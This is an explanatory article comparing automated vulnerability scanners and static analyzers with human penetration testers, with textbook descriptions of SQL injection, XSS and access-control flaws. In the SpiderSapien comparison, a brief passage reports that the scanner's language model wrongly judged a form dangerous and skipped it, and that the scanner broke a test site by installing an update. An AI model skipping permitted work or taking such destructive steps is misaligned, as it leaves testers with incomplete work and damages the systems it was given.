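# Automated vulnerability scanners versus human penetration testers in software security

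## What is being compared, and how a security test is scored

Security testing is the practice of attacking or inspecting software, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Programs do part of the work, and can send thousands of inputs to a website or search millions of lines of code without a break. The rest is done by people, the best known of whom are penetration testers, who spend days or weeks trying to break into a system and then write up how they did it. In the 1970s the US government and its contractors were already sending "tiger teams" against their own shared computers, and the teams nearly always got in. Since about 2024 there have also been AI agents, which do not fit neatly into either category. They are language models that use tools in a loop to read code, run programs and act on the results.

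### Three flaws in one shop

A small online shop might have flaws in its search box, its feature for attaching photos to reviews, and the page where customers look up their orders.

The search box takes whatever the customer types and pastes it into a command for the shop's database. A customer who types "red shoes" gets red shoes. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by some database commands makes the database run them, and can read or alter the accounts of everyone who has ever bought anything. (This is SQL injection, after the language of the commands.)

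The photo feature relies on an image parser, the code that opens the file. The parser reads the picture's dimensions from the top of the file, reserves enough memory for a picture of that size and copies the pixels in. If the file holds more pixels than its stated dimensions allow, the copy runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. This usually crashes the program, but a skilled attacker may be able to choose what the copy overwrites and so take over the server.

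A customer looks up her order at a URL ending in 1041, changes the number to 1042, and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. The page fetches whichever order matches the number it receives, as the programmer intended, but nobody wrote a check that the order belongs to the person requesting it.

All of these are vulnerabilities. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), which compares testing techniques on a medical records system, uses the US National Vulnerability Database's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in code that, when someone exploits it, harms confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data becomes wrong) or availability (the service goes down). The search box and the image parser contain implementation bugs, so a programmer could point to the faulty lines. The order page has a design flaw, since the fault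 lies in what the shop's builders decided, or forgot to decide, the page should do. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), which reports a trial of code-checking tools at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a wider definition that explicitly includes weaknesses in requirements and design.

An exploit is the input or sequence of actions that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. The order page's exploit is one changed digit, while the image parser's is a carefully built file that may take far longer to make than the flaw took to find. Exploits also help settle whether a bug matters. Delaitre and colleagues define a bug as a defect that may or may not lead to a vulnerability, and for nearly all the bugs in one of their test programs they supplied an input that triggers the bug, to prove it is real. Such an input might only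 crash the program, without giving an attacker control of it.

### The testers, and what they have to work with

A web scanner is a program that crawls a running web application and sends it attack inputs. The industry calls this dynamic application security testing, or DAST. A scanner pointed at the shop would follow the links, find the search box and try typing database commands into it.

A static analyzer looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it, an approach called static application security testing (SAST). It might flag the line that inserts the customer's text into the database command, and could do so before the shop opens.

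A fuzzer runs software on many generated inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of failure. Image parsers are a natural target because damaged image files are easy to generate by the million.

On the human side, a penetration test is an authorized attack on a system by skilled people, limited in time and scope, to find and demonstrate vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues distinguish systematic testing, in which the analyst writes test cases beforehand and works through them, from exploratory testing, in which the analyst improvises from experience. Code reviewers read the source code instead of attacking the system. Bug bounty hunters are outsiders who respond to a standing offer of payment for vulnerabilities and choose their own targets and hours. Exploit developers start from a known flaw and build an attack that uses it.

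The table gives the usual arrangements, though all of them vary.

| Tester | Source code | Running system | Login | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scanner | No | Yes | Often | Minutes to hours |
| Static analyzer | Yes | No | No | Minutes to hours |
| Fuzzer | Helpful | The program, or one part of it | Rarely | As long as the computers are free |
| Penetration tester | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Days or weeks |
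| Code reviewer | Yes | Optional | Optional | Depends on the amount of code |
| Bug bounty hunter | If it is public | Yes | An ordinary customer's | No fixed limit |
| Exploit developer | Sometimes | A copy to practise on | Depends on the flaw | Days to months |
| AI agent | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Until the budget runs out |

These arrangements affect the results a good deal. A tester with two accounts can prove the flaw in a minute by logging in as one customer and opening the other's order, while a tester without an account never reaches the shop's order page. Testers call a test black box if they receive no information about the target, white box if they receive full details, and grey box for anything in between. In its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), a guide for businesses that handle payment cards, the PCI Security Standards Council considers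 black-box tests of little value for its purposes because they may take more time and money. It also finds that informed testers produce more accurate and thorough results.

Comparisons of people and tools are often partly comparisons of people without the source code and tools with it. In the study by Elder and colleagues, the penetration testers worked without the source code because the medical records system had nearly four million lines, too many to read by hand.

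### A vulnerability scan is a different product from a penetration test

Buyers often confuse vulnerability scans with penetration tests, and some firms sell both. The PCI Security Standards Council complained in 2015 that the difference "still causes confusion within the industry".

A vulnerability scan works mostly by lookup. The scanner identifies the software on each machine and matches it against a database of known vulnerabilities, as Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues explain in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). It is good at finding outdated versions, missing patches and bad settings, and it takes seconds or minutes per machine. A penetration test is mostly manual, though the tester may well start with a scan. It lasts days or weeks and aims to defeat the system's defences rather than list its weak points. The PCI Security Standards Council's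 standard requires a scan at least every three months and a penetration test at least once a year. The Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and a penetration test to trying to pick the lock.

If the shop's image parser is a popular library with a published flaw, a scan has a good chance of catching the flaw from the version number alone. If the shop's own programmer wrote the parser, no database lists it, and none lists the order page either. Under the Council's rules, an external scan passes when the report contains no vulnerability ranked medium or high, so the shop could pass even if any customer could read any other customer's orders.

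A penetration test is not a complete inventory of vulnerabilities. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likens it to a health check at the doctor's, which seems about right because the doctor measures some things and not others. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a covert test, which the organization's technical staff do not know about, normally uses the most basic vulnerabilities available to get in and does not try to identify every one. For example, a tester who gets the whole database through the search box may never test the image parser.

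### Deciding what counts as a failure

Scarfone and colleagues describe testing as exercising a system under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. In automated testing, the expected behaviour comes from an oracle, which is any mechanism that automatically determines whether a test exposed a real failure.

The image parser has an excellent oracle, because a crash is a failure in any program and a computer can detect one without understanding what the program is for. The search box has a fairly good one, because a database error message in the reply is a strong hint that the customer's text reached the database as a command. The order page has no ready-made oracle. When the customer asks for order 1042, the server returns a complete page, just as it does for order 1041. Recognizing this as a failure requires knowing that customers may see only their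 own orders. The business sets that rule and may never have written it down. A person testing the shop would assume it without thinking, but someone has to specify it for a tool.

Triage follows any test because both oracles and people make mistakes. It means checking the reports to remove false and duplicate ones, then ranking the rest by severity, or how much harm each could do. Many organizations rank with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an open framework that gives each flaw a score out of ten. Scanners often assign their own severity levels too, but Scarfone and colleagues warn against accepting these levels without review. In their example, a scanner marks a file server as a moderate risk because it transmits passwords unencrypted. If the server is public and uses no passwords, the real risk might be much lower.

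A scanner can also underrate flaws that are more serious in combination. Suppose an error message in the shop reveals which email addresses have accounts, and the login page permits unlimited password guesses. A scanner might rate each flaw as minor, but together they let an attacker identify customers' accounts and keep guessing their passwords. Scarfone and colleagues consider penetration testing more reliable for judging vulnerabilities in combination, because most penetration testers look for such combinations.

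### Precision and recall

Two numbers summarize how well a tester did. Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, and recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the tester found:

precision = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ all reports

recall = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ all vulnerabilities present

Say a tool raises 200 alerts on a system with 100 flaws, and 40 of the alerts are real, each pointing to a different flaw. Its precision is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. Its recall is 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. The other 160 alerts are false positives, and the 60 flaws it missed are false negatives. If triage takes fifteen minutes per alert, the full list takes 50 hours, 40 of them spent on false positives.

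The F1 score is the standard way to combine precision and recall into one number. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is about 0.27. But a tool that raised only 50 alerts, 20 of them real, would have 40% precision and 20% recall, and the same F1 score. It would take a quarter of the triage time and miss 80 flaws instead of 60. Which tool is better depends on who is paying for the triage and what damage the missed flaws can do. Delaitre and colleagues prefer to keep the two measures separate largely for this reason.

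Precision also depends heavily on the test material. If half the code samples in a test set are flawed, a tool that flags every sample has 50% precision, even though it hasn't distinguished flawed code from sound code. In real code, where perhaps one place in a thousand is flawed, the same tool would have 0.1% precision. Delaitre and colleagues therefore also use a discrimination rate, which credits a tool only if it flags the flawed version of a piece of code but not the repaired version, so a tool that flags everything scores zero.

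### The missing denominator

Precision on real software is laborious to measure but possible: somebody checks the alerts. Recall is another matter, because the formula needs the number of vulnerabilities present, and for real software nobody has the full list. (Anyone who had it would hardly need the test.)

According to Delaitre and colleagues, a good test set would resemble real code, come with a list of its bugs, and contain enough of them to support statistics. Any two of these are easy to get, but all three are hard to get together. Large production programs are realistic and full of bugs, but nobody knows where all the bugs are. Publicly reported vulnerabilities are real and known, but any one program has too few of them for statistics. Small artificial programs can supply thousands of known bugs, but their code is much simpler than anything a business runs.

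To get round this, Delaitre and colleagues planted bugs in real software. They collected 49 previously reported bugs in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and added 26 of their own. The idea was sensible but only partly worked. The tools found planted and existing bugs at different rates, which they take to mean that the planted ones need to be better. The 49 existing bugs may well also be easier to find than those still undiscovered, since somebody had already found them.

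Other studies pool everything that any tester found and use the total as the denominator. The resulting recall is an upper bound, because the total leaves out flaws that no tester found. If the 100 flaws in the example were only the known ones, and another 100 were undiscovered, the tool's true recall would be 20% rather than 40%. Missed flaws can also affect measured precision. Elder and colleagues caution that an alert that looks false against a benchmark may be a real flaw that the benchmark's makers missed.

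All this matters more because attackers and defenders don't look for the same flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one. Anderson wrote that a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 but has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's, though his assumptions actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. As he puts it, "different testers find different bugs". The model is surely too pessimistic in treating every bug as equally hard to find, since everyone finds the easy flaws first. But it gives recall a practical meaning, because if the attacker's flaw is a random draw from all the flaws present, the defender's recall is the chance of having already found it.

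The same reasoning applies to a test that finds nothing. If a tool has a 40% chance of catching any given flaw, independently of the others, it will report nothing 60% of the time on a system with one flaw and about 8% of the time on a system with five. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that a system doesn't have many flaws, but weak evidence that it has none. The 40% is also an average over kinds of flaw. A tool without the right oracle has almost no chance of catching the flaw in the shop's order page, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. So a buyer needs to know which flaws each kind of test can catch that the others would miss, and how much a clean result from each should lower the estimate of remaining flaws.

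## Web scanners: crawling an application and sending it known attacks

A web scanner attacks an application from outside, through the same pages an ordinary visitor uses, so it needs no source code and works whatever language the application is written in. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a scanner into three modules. The crawler follows links to find the application's pages and every place where a visitor can enter input. The attack module sends hostile input to those places, and the analysis module checks the replies for signs that an attack worked.

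### One flaw, from crawl to report

To test scanners, Doupé and colleagues built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko and planted flaws in it. One flaw is in the search function, which repeats the visitor's query on the results page without removing any code from it. If the query contains JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages, the visitor's browser runs it. An attacker can hide such a search in a link and send it to someone else, whose browser then runs the attacker's script as if it were part of the site. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS, and this type is called reflected XSS because the site sends the script straight back in its reply.

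The search box is at the top of every page, so the crawler easily finds it on the home page and records that it accepts text.

The attack module then submits test text to the site's inputs. One efficient routine begins with random text mixed with characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets and quotation marks. If the site strips or alters these characters, the scanner moves on to the next input. If they come back unchanged, it sends the full range of script attacks, starting with the standard `<script>alert('xss')</script>`, which makes the browser display a harmless pop-up message. It also tries variants in case the site filters the obvious version, such as writing "script" in mixed upper and lower case or attaching a script to an image.

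If the analysis module finds the script intact in the reply, the scanner reports reflected XSS. For SQL injection, the scanner may instead look for a database error message, or tell the database to wait twenty seconds and time the reply. WackoPicko also has a form that lets a visitor run commands on the server but never displays their output. Burp, the only scanner that found this flaw, made the server send itself a hundred test messages and detected that the page had become much slower.

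These oracles work across applications because a database error means much the same thing on a photo site as on a bank's. The attack strings can be reused too, but somebody has to write them. Trickel, Pagani and colleagues (2023), in *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher*, say that scanners miss some flaws because they rely on these hand-curated lists. *AWE* (2026), which presents an AI-driven alternative, likewise criticizes current products, including Burp Suite and the open-source ZAP, for replaying stored strings and being unable to compose a new one when a site filters its input in an unusual way.

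Network scanners do the lookups described earlier. One could report that the shop's web server is two years out of date, but it would not enter anything into the site's search box.

### Eleven scanners on one photo site

WackoPicko is a website where users can upload photos, comment on them and buy high-quality versions with discount coupons. Doupé and colleagues planted sixteen vulnerabilities in it, of kinds common on real sites. Because they had a list of the planted flaws, they could measure scanners' recall, though only on one fairly small site.

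They ran eleven scanners on it, eight proprietary and three open source, in three configurations. In the simplest, they gave the scanner the address of the home page and told it to look for every type of vulnerability. In the next, they also supplied a username and password or a recorded login. In the last, before starting the scan, a person browsed to the vulnerable pages, uploaded a picture, bought another and applied a coupon while the scanner recorded the traffic. Six scanners found an XSS flaw behind a form written in Flash, a now-defunct technology for interactive content, but only after a person had visited the form.

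Even so, no scanner found any of these eight flaws in any configuration:

| Flaw | How an attacker uses it |
|---|---|
| Predictable session number | Guess the number that identifies a logged-in administrator |
| Weak password | Log in as "admin" with the password "admin" |
| Parameter manipulation | Change the user number in a URL to read another user's profile |
| Stored SQL injection | Register with database commands as a first name, then open the page of users with similar names |
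| Directory traversal | Give an uploaded picture a tag that makes it overwrite a file elsewhere on the server |
| Multi-step stored XSS | Put a script in a comment on a picture, then confirm the preview |
| Forceful browsing | Open a high-quality picture's URL without buying the picture |
| Coupon flaw | Apply one coupon repeatedly until the order costs nothing |

Together, the eleven scanners found half of the sixteen flaws. The best four found six each, or 38%. A group of students with average security skills found fifteen, missing only the forceful browsing flaw. Comparing the group's pooled findings with those of single scanners favors the students, and most of the scanners finished within half an hour. Still, the result suggests that the flaws the scanners missed were not especially hard for people to find.

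A scanner's price was a poor guide to its performance. Doupé and colleagues scored each scanner on the vulnerabilities it found, giving more points for those that were harder to reach and detect. Acunetix scored highest, with 14. Burp, at £125, scored 13, the same as WebInspect at $6,000 to $30,000. AppScan, the most expensive at up to $32,500, scored 10, and the free w3af scored 9. Two scanners that cost $10,000 each scored 6 and 4. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, and the ranking might have been different on another site.

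The number of false positives varied widely. Milescan raised none, while WebInspect raised 215 in the simplest configuration and 317 once it had a login. Most of them wrongly reported that the server was revealing where it kept its files. In some cases the scanner had caused the false report itself by posting file names to the site's guestbook during one attack and then finding them on the guestbook page during another.

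*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) calls triage the most costly stage of managing vulnerabilities and the hardest to automate. It also says web scanners have high recall. This is hard to reconcile with the WackoPicko results, unless the paper means only recall on the kinds of flaw that scanners test for, on pages they have reached.

### How a crawler gets stuck

Reaching the page that contains a flaw is often the hard part for a scanner. Doupé and colleagues point out that a scanner with weak attacks might still find a flaw, but no scanner can find one on a page it never reaches.

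Several of the eleven scanners failed to fill in forms correctly. WackoPicko's guestbook requires both a name and a comment, but w3af put its attack in one field and left the other blank, so the site rejected every attempt. Burp and N-Stalker did not recognize the comment box as a text field. No scanner uploaded a picture unaided, and only two did after a person had shown them how, so the rest could not reach the directory traversal flaw.

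Longer sequences of steps are harder still. Many crawlers, including ZAP's, visit URLs in the order they find them. This suits a site full of articles, but it rarely completes a task whose steps must be done in order. *YURASCANNER* (Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an XSS flaw in a form for creating coupons. To reach it, a crawler has to click through three menus, press "Create", fill in the form and press "Save". If each step offered ten choices, a crawler choosing at random would get all six right about once in a million attempts.

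A scanner also changes the application's state as it clicks. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) defines state as any data that the application uses to determine its output, such as whether the visitor has logged in or what is in the shopping cart. If a scanner attacking a login form succeeds in logging in, its next attempt comes from a logged-in user and may run different server code from the code it meant to test. The home page may also now link to the customer's account, but a crawler that has marked the home page as visited will not return to find the link. Some changes, such as completing a purchase, cannot be undone.

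Crawlers can also miss flaws that depend on code running in the visitor's browser. One of WackoPicko's XSS flaws is in a form that JavaScript builds, piecing together the address to which the form sends its contents. A crawler that searches the page's text for addresses won't find this one. Only three of the eleven scanners caught the flaw, and in a separate test of link-finding, four of the eleven showed no ability to run JavaScript.

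### Attacks that take effect on a later page

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, examined which classes of flaws scanners catch. They tested a set of leading products, which would have cost over $100,000 to buy, on old versions of popular web applications and on a site of their own with about 90 confirmed vulnerabilities.

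The scanners did relatively well on textbook reflected XSS and SQL injection, information leaks, badly configured servers and flaws in how a site keeps track of logged-in users. Bau and colleagues say this is partly because tests for these flaws are easy to write and their results are easy to interpret. The scanners did badly on newer forms of injection and on cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser submit a request. Vendors had written few tests for these flaws. No scanner detected a script on the login page that recorded the visitor's keystrokes, which the researchers suggest may be because the payment card rules did not require such a check. No scanner was among the top three in every category.

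Scanners also did poorly at detecting stored attacks. In stored XSS, the site saves the attacker's script in its database and later serves it on another page, which may be visible only to a different user. A scanner that checks only the immediate reply, such as a page confirming that a comment was posted, misses the flaw. To find it, the scanner has to load the right page later, possibly under another login, and match what appears there to input it submitted much earlier. Bau and colleagues recommend that scanners model the application's database better, and report that one vendor's chief technology officer acknowledged the weakness.

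The WackoPicko results fit this account. Ten of the eleven scanners, some with help, found the stored XSS in the guestbook, where the script reappears on the guestbook page itself. None found the one in the picture comments, where the visitor has to confirm a preview before the comment is posted. The preview page neutralizes scripts, but the finished page doesn't. Doupé and colleagues think most of the scanners tested the preview, got a harmless reply and moved on, so the shortcut that saves time on a search box probably made them miss this flaw. WebInspect posted a comment containing a working attack but failed to report it.

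WackoPicko has a stored SQL injection flaw in which commands that an attacker enters as a first name do nothing until somebody opens the page of similar names. Five scanners could create accounts on WackoPicko, but none found the flaw, and they may not have tested for it.

### When a successful attack looks like an ordinary page

One scanner, NTOSpider, logged in to WackoPicko's administrator page by trying "admin" as both the username and the password. It did not report this, even though the site responded differently than it did to every other login attempt.

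WackoPicko's profile page has the same flaw as the shop's order page. Only three scanners changed the user number in the URL, and only NTOSpider used a number that worked. Even then, it had no way to tell that the attack had succeeded, because none of the eleven scanners identified which pages required a login.

The server's reply is not much help in detecting such flaws. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a plugin for WordPress, the website-building software. A shop manager could change one number in a request to replace an administrator's email address with her own, then ask for a password reset and take over the site. If the number she guessed belonged to no administrator, the plugin changed nothing but still returned a success message. A scanner relying on that message would report a takeover that had not happened. Another application in the paper's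 collection let a user delete somebody else's account and replied only by redirecting the browser, with no clear sign of success.

ZAP and Burp Suite deal with this by having the user write down who may do what, and the scanner uses these rules as its oracle. *Anota* (2025), which tests tools on flaws in applications' business rules, finds that setting up ZAP's checks correctly requires in-depth knowledge of ZAP. The checks also missed several vulnerabilities because they could not distinguish permission to read something from permission to change it.

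Dharmaadi and colleagues automate more of the work by observing the application from inside the server. Their tool logs in under several roles, such as customer and administrator, and records which requests are available to each. It then sends a restricted request from the wrong account, or substitutes another user's number, and checks whether the altered value appears in a command to the database. It reproduced 16 of 17 known access-control flaws and found 26 new ones. But somebody has to set up the accounts and give the tool access to the running code, which a web scanner normally lacks. The tool also assumes that any function hidden from ordinary users is meant to be forbidden to them, which is usually correct.

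I can't see a comparable shortcut for detecting that a coupon can be applied repeatedly to one order. Each time the customer applies it, the site returns a valid page with a lower price, as its programmers intended for the first use. The scanner would need the rule that each order gets only one discount, but another shop might well allow several.

Access control has meanwhile become a bigger concern. When Doupé and colleagues built their site, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the ten most serious web risks, ranked XSS first and broken access control tenth. By 2025, Dharmaadi and colleagues cited OWASP as ranking broken access control first. Developers may have become better at preventing the flaws that tools can find, though OWASP has also changed how it compiles the list.

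### What later scanners fixed

When the 2012 scanner in *Enemy of the State* sends the same request twice and gets a different page, it infers that something in between changed the application's state. It compares pages by their links and forms, which determine what a visitor can do next, and ignores the text. It then guesses which request caused the change, favouring recent ones and those that submit certain kinds of form. With the resulting map of states, it can test the home page both before and after login, and delay requests that are likely to change the state.

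Later research scanners worked on the other obstacles. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools, credits Black Widow (2021) with tracking how an action in one part of an application affects another, which helps with stored attacks. It also describes Black Ostrich (2023), which reads a form's rules for valid input and works out an entry that satisfies them, such as a properly formed email address. The scanner built by Stafeev and colleagues uses a language model to choose the next step in a task, and found 12 previously unknown XSS flaws where Black Widow found three. AI agents that drive a browser take this approach further. *WebMaze* (2026), which proposes a defence against scanners built on language models, still lists multi-step workflows as a weakness of conventional scanners.

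Good comparisons are scarce. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) cites a review that catalogued 30 web scanners and found effectiveness measurements for only 12. Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues published the most recent broad comparison in *SpiderSapien* (2026), but it is not independent because they made one of the scanners. They ran seven scanners for eight hours each on nine open-source applications, including WordPress, and checked every reported XSS flaw by hand.

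| Scanner | Confirmed XSS flaws | Applications with a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SpiderSapien | 32 | 7 |
| YuraScanner | 24 | 1 |
| Arachni | 3 | 1 |
| EvoCrawl | 2 | 2 |
| Black Ostrich | 1 | 1 |
| ZAP | 0 | 0 |
| Wapiti | 0 | 0 |

Arachni's three findings are doubtful because it used the same attack string in every test. Once the site had stored one copy, every later test appeared to succeed. The other scanners gave each attack a unique label and raised no false positives.

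SpiderSapien's advantage comes largely from examining pages as a person would see them. Modern pages often have buttons that are not marked as buttons in the code, so SpiderSapien checks whether the mouse pointer would change shape over an element and whether something else is covering it. It uses a language model to fill in forms. SpiderSapien was the only scanner to create a task in Kanboard, a task management program that was one of the nine applications.

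The makers of a tool can easily choose tests that suit it, and this comparison covers only XSS in PHP applications. The zeros for ZAP and Wapiti are still striking, because a scanner can reliably tell whether an XSS attack has worked, and the scanners had eight hours per application.

Olsson and colleagues also repeated the runs for two of the scanners. YuraScanner found 24 flaws in the first run and 11 in the second, with 8 found in both. In one application, SpiderSapien found 19 flaws and then 17, with 12 found in both, so the two runs together found 24. In another, it found 2 and then 9, and all seven extra flaws were in one form. In the first run, SpiderSapien had changed its own username before it reached that form, and the language model then classified the form as dangerous and skipped it. In a third application, it tried to install an update and broke the whole site. Olsson and colleagues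 suggest that longer or repeated scans would miss fewer flaws. That seems right for flaws that depend on the order of clicks, but repeated scans still wouldn't establish who is allowed to read order 1042.

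## Static analyzers: searching code without running it

A static analyzer reads an application's code instead of visiting its pages, so forms and logins can't block it, and it can check the code for an administrator's page as easily as the code for the home page. But it doesn't observe the program's responses, so it has to infer from the code alone what a hostile input would do.

### From pattern rules to taint tracking

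The simplest analyzers search for calls to risky functions. In the programming language C, `strcpy` copies text to a new place in memory without checking that it fits, and careless use of it has caused many memory flaws. Flawfinder has a database of such functions and estimates the risk of each call from the values the programmer passes to it. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested it along with five other analyzers. Analyzers that search this way work even on code that won't compile, but they can't determine whether an attacker controls the text being copied, so they also flag harmless lines.

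Taint tracking tries to answer that question. It marks data from outside the program as tainted and follows it through the code. Suppose the shop's search box also lets customers choose how to sort the results:

```
1  words = request.get("search")
2  sorting = request.get("sort")
3  if sorting is neither "price" nor "name": sorting = "name"
4  command = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + words + "' ORDER BY " + sorting
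5  database.run(command)
```

Line 1 is a source, a place where outside data enters, so the analyzer marks `words` as tainted. Line 4 pastes `words` into `command`, so `command` becomes tainted too. Line 5 is a sink, an operation that is dangerous to perform on tainted data. The analyzer has found a path from source to sink, so it reports SQL injection.

The programmer can fix this by changing line 1 to `words = escape_sql(request.get("search"))`. The function escapes quotation marks and other special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text. If the analyzer lists `escape_sql` as a sanitizing step, it removes the taint from `words`.

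The customer's choice of sorting also travels from a source to the sink, but it is harmless because line 3 replaces anything other than "price" or "name". An analyzer that accepts only listed functions as sanitizing steps will raise a false alarm about it. Incomplete lists also cause missed flaws. An analyzer whose list of sources omits the database would miss WackoPicko's stored SQL injection.

The flaw in the shop's order page is harder for a static analyzer to find, because it is a missing check and no step in the code is dangerous in itself. *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, 2015) says that these tools have very limited ability to detect weaknesses in requirements and design. It cites an estimate that roughly half of all security weaknesses arise during coding, which would leave many of the rest largely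 undetectable by these tools.

### Why no analyzer can be right about every program

Better lists would help, but no analyzer can find every flaw in every program without raising false alarms. A program might perform some harmless calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, paste a visitor's text into a database command. This program is vulnerable only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect analyzer would have to determine, for any calculation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Running the calculation doesn't settle the matter, because one that is still going after a year might still finish.

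Designers therefore have to choose which errors to accept. An analyzer can treat every path through the code as possible, which catches more flaws but also flags paths that no input can trigger. It can instead report only the most convincing paths and miss more flaws. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe a comparison of three commercial tools on software from the telecoms company Ericsson. PolySpace had a high rate of false alarms, while Coverity and Klocwork seemed to miss real flaws in order to avoid false alarms. Coverity and Klocwork also found largely different flaws, so neither could replace the other despite their similar priorities.

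### Recall on real flaws

Lipp and colleagues ran five free analyzers and one commercial one on 27 open-source programs containing 192 publicly reported flaws. They knew which functions each flaw affected, so they could measure recall. The commercial tool, which they don't name, did best. How well it did depends on what counts as finding a flaw:

| What the tool has to do | Flaws missed by the best single tool | Flaws missed by the best combination |
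|---|---|---|
| Raise any warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| Raise a warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Raise a warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

The first row is lenient because it credits a tool even when its warning is about something else. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) ran five C and C++ analyzers on 815 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. A single tool could raise a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, close to the 53% in the first row. But at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. The last row may be too strict, because a warning in just one affected function could lead a programmer to the flaw.

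Even a relevant warning may point to the wrong line. One of the flaws, in the library Libxml2, occurs when the program adds one to the length of a piece of text. If the text is extremely long, the result can wrap around to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory, and a later `strcpy` writes past the end of it. None of the six tools flagged the addition. Three flagged the `strcpy`, where the damage occurs, but a tool with a rule against `strcpy` would flag that line even if the addition were correct. A programmer who checked only the copy could easily conclude that the memory was large enough.

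Combining tools found more flaws but left more code to check. In the first row, the best combination used five of the six analyzers and found 34 more flaws than the commercial tool alone. (The paper's summary gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those are numbers of flaws, and the gain was 11 to 17 points.) The combination also flagged another 15% of the programs' 55,203 functions, which adds about 8,300 functions to check, or roughly 240 for each additional flaw. Some of the gain was probably luck, since flagging that many functions at random would also hit a few of the missed flaws.

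The tools did better on memory flaws than on most other kinds, but they still missed 32% to 66% of them, depending on how strictly the researchers counted. The tools found and correctly classified only two of the 19 flaws that involved unchecked input or faulty control flow, such as an endless loop.

Flawfinder did surprisingly well for a tool based on pattern rules. It beat Infer, Meta's more sophisticated analyzer, on every measure while flagging about as many functions. It also roughly matched CodeQL, which tracks the flow of data, when a warning in one affected function was enough to count a flaw as found. These results are only weak evidence against the more sophisticated methods, though. CodeQL ran for over two weeks on Binutils, a collection of 19 programs, without producing any results, so it scored zero on the 59 flaws there. The version of Infer tested was from 2018, because later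 ones could not run on the old system that some of the programs needed.

### Why artificial tests give higher scores

Lipp and colleagues report that many studies on artificial code find detection rates of around 80%. In one, Infer detected 79% of the flaws it was tested on in Juliet, a collection of test programs from the US National Security Agency. Each Juliet program is only a page or two long and contains exactly one flawed function, so little code separates a flaw's cause from its effect. Juliet's makers also chose some kinds of flaw because existing tools could already catch them, which helps the tools' scores. Other test suites plant bugs by altering a single instruction.

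Publicly reported flaws have the opposite bias. In a survey that Lipp and colleagues cite, 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyzer. Their programmers have presumably fixed many of the flaws that analyzers find easily, often before anyone else saw the code. The flaws that get reported are therefore likely to be harder than average for analyzers to find, so the recall figures in the table may understate the share of flaws an analyzer would catch in newly written code.

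Artificial tests can be hard for analyzers. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi ran three commercial analyzers on 21,265 Juliet programs in C and C++ and 7,516 in Java, using only kinds of flaw that all three tools were supposed to detect. Average recall was close to or below 50%, and none of the tools detected six of the 22 kinds of C and C++ flaw in any test program. The researchers describe this recall as comparable to random guessing or worse. But a coin toss that found half of the flaws would also flag half of the sound functions, so the comparison is unfair to any tool that flags fewer of them.

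NIST has compared analyzers in its Static Analysis Tool Expositions since 2008. For the sixth, which ran from 2018 to 2023, Delaitre and colleagues planted bugs in Wireshark. In their 2023 report for NIST, they found that the tools' effectiveness varied considerably with the test program, the class of bug and the bug's complexity. A vendor's claim that its analyzer finds 80% of flaws therefore means little unless the reader knows which programs and bugs it was tested on.

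### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who developed Coverity, recall in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that customers easily came to ignore the tool when its false alarm rate exceeded about 30%. Real bugs got lost among the false ones. People also tended to label alerts they did not understand as false, which reduced their trust in the tool even when the alerts were correct. The company aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks, and usually preferred missing a bug to raising more false alarms.

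Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* The developers thought the tools were useful, but false alarms and badly presented warnings put them off.

Developers also make the opposite mistake of believing false alarms. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe a study of four Ericsson products in which developers recognized only 37.5% of the false alarms as false. In an earlier study by the same team, developers judged real flaws well but did no better than chance on false alarms, and experience didn't help. A developer who believes a false alarm may "fix" sound code and introduce a new bug, so a high false alarm rate can damage the software as well as waste time. This is a serious drawback for static analysis, which raised many more false alarms than penetration testing did on three medical records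 systems.

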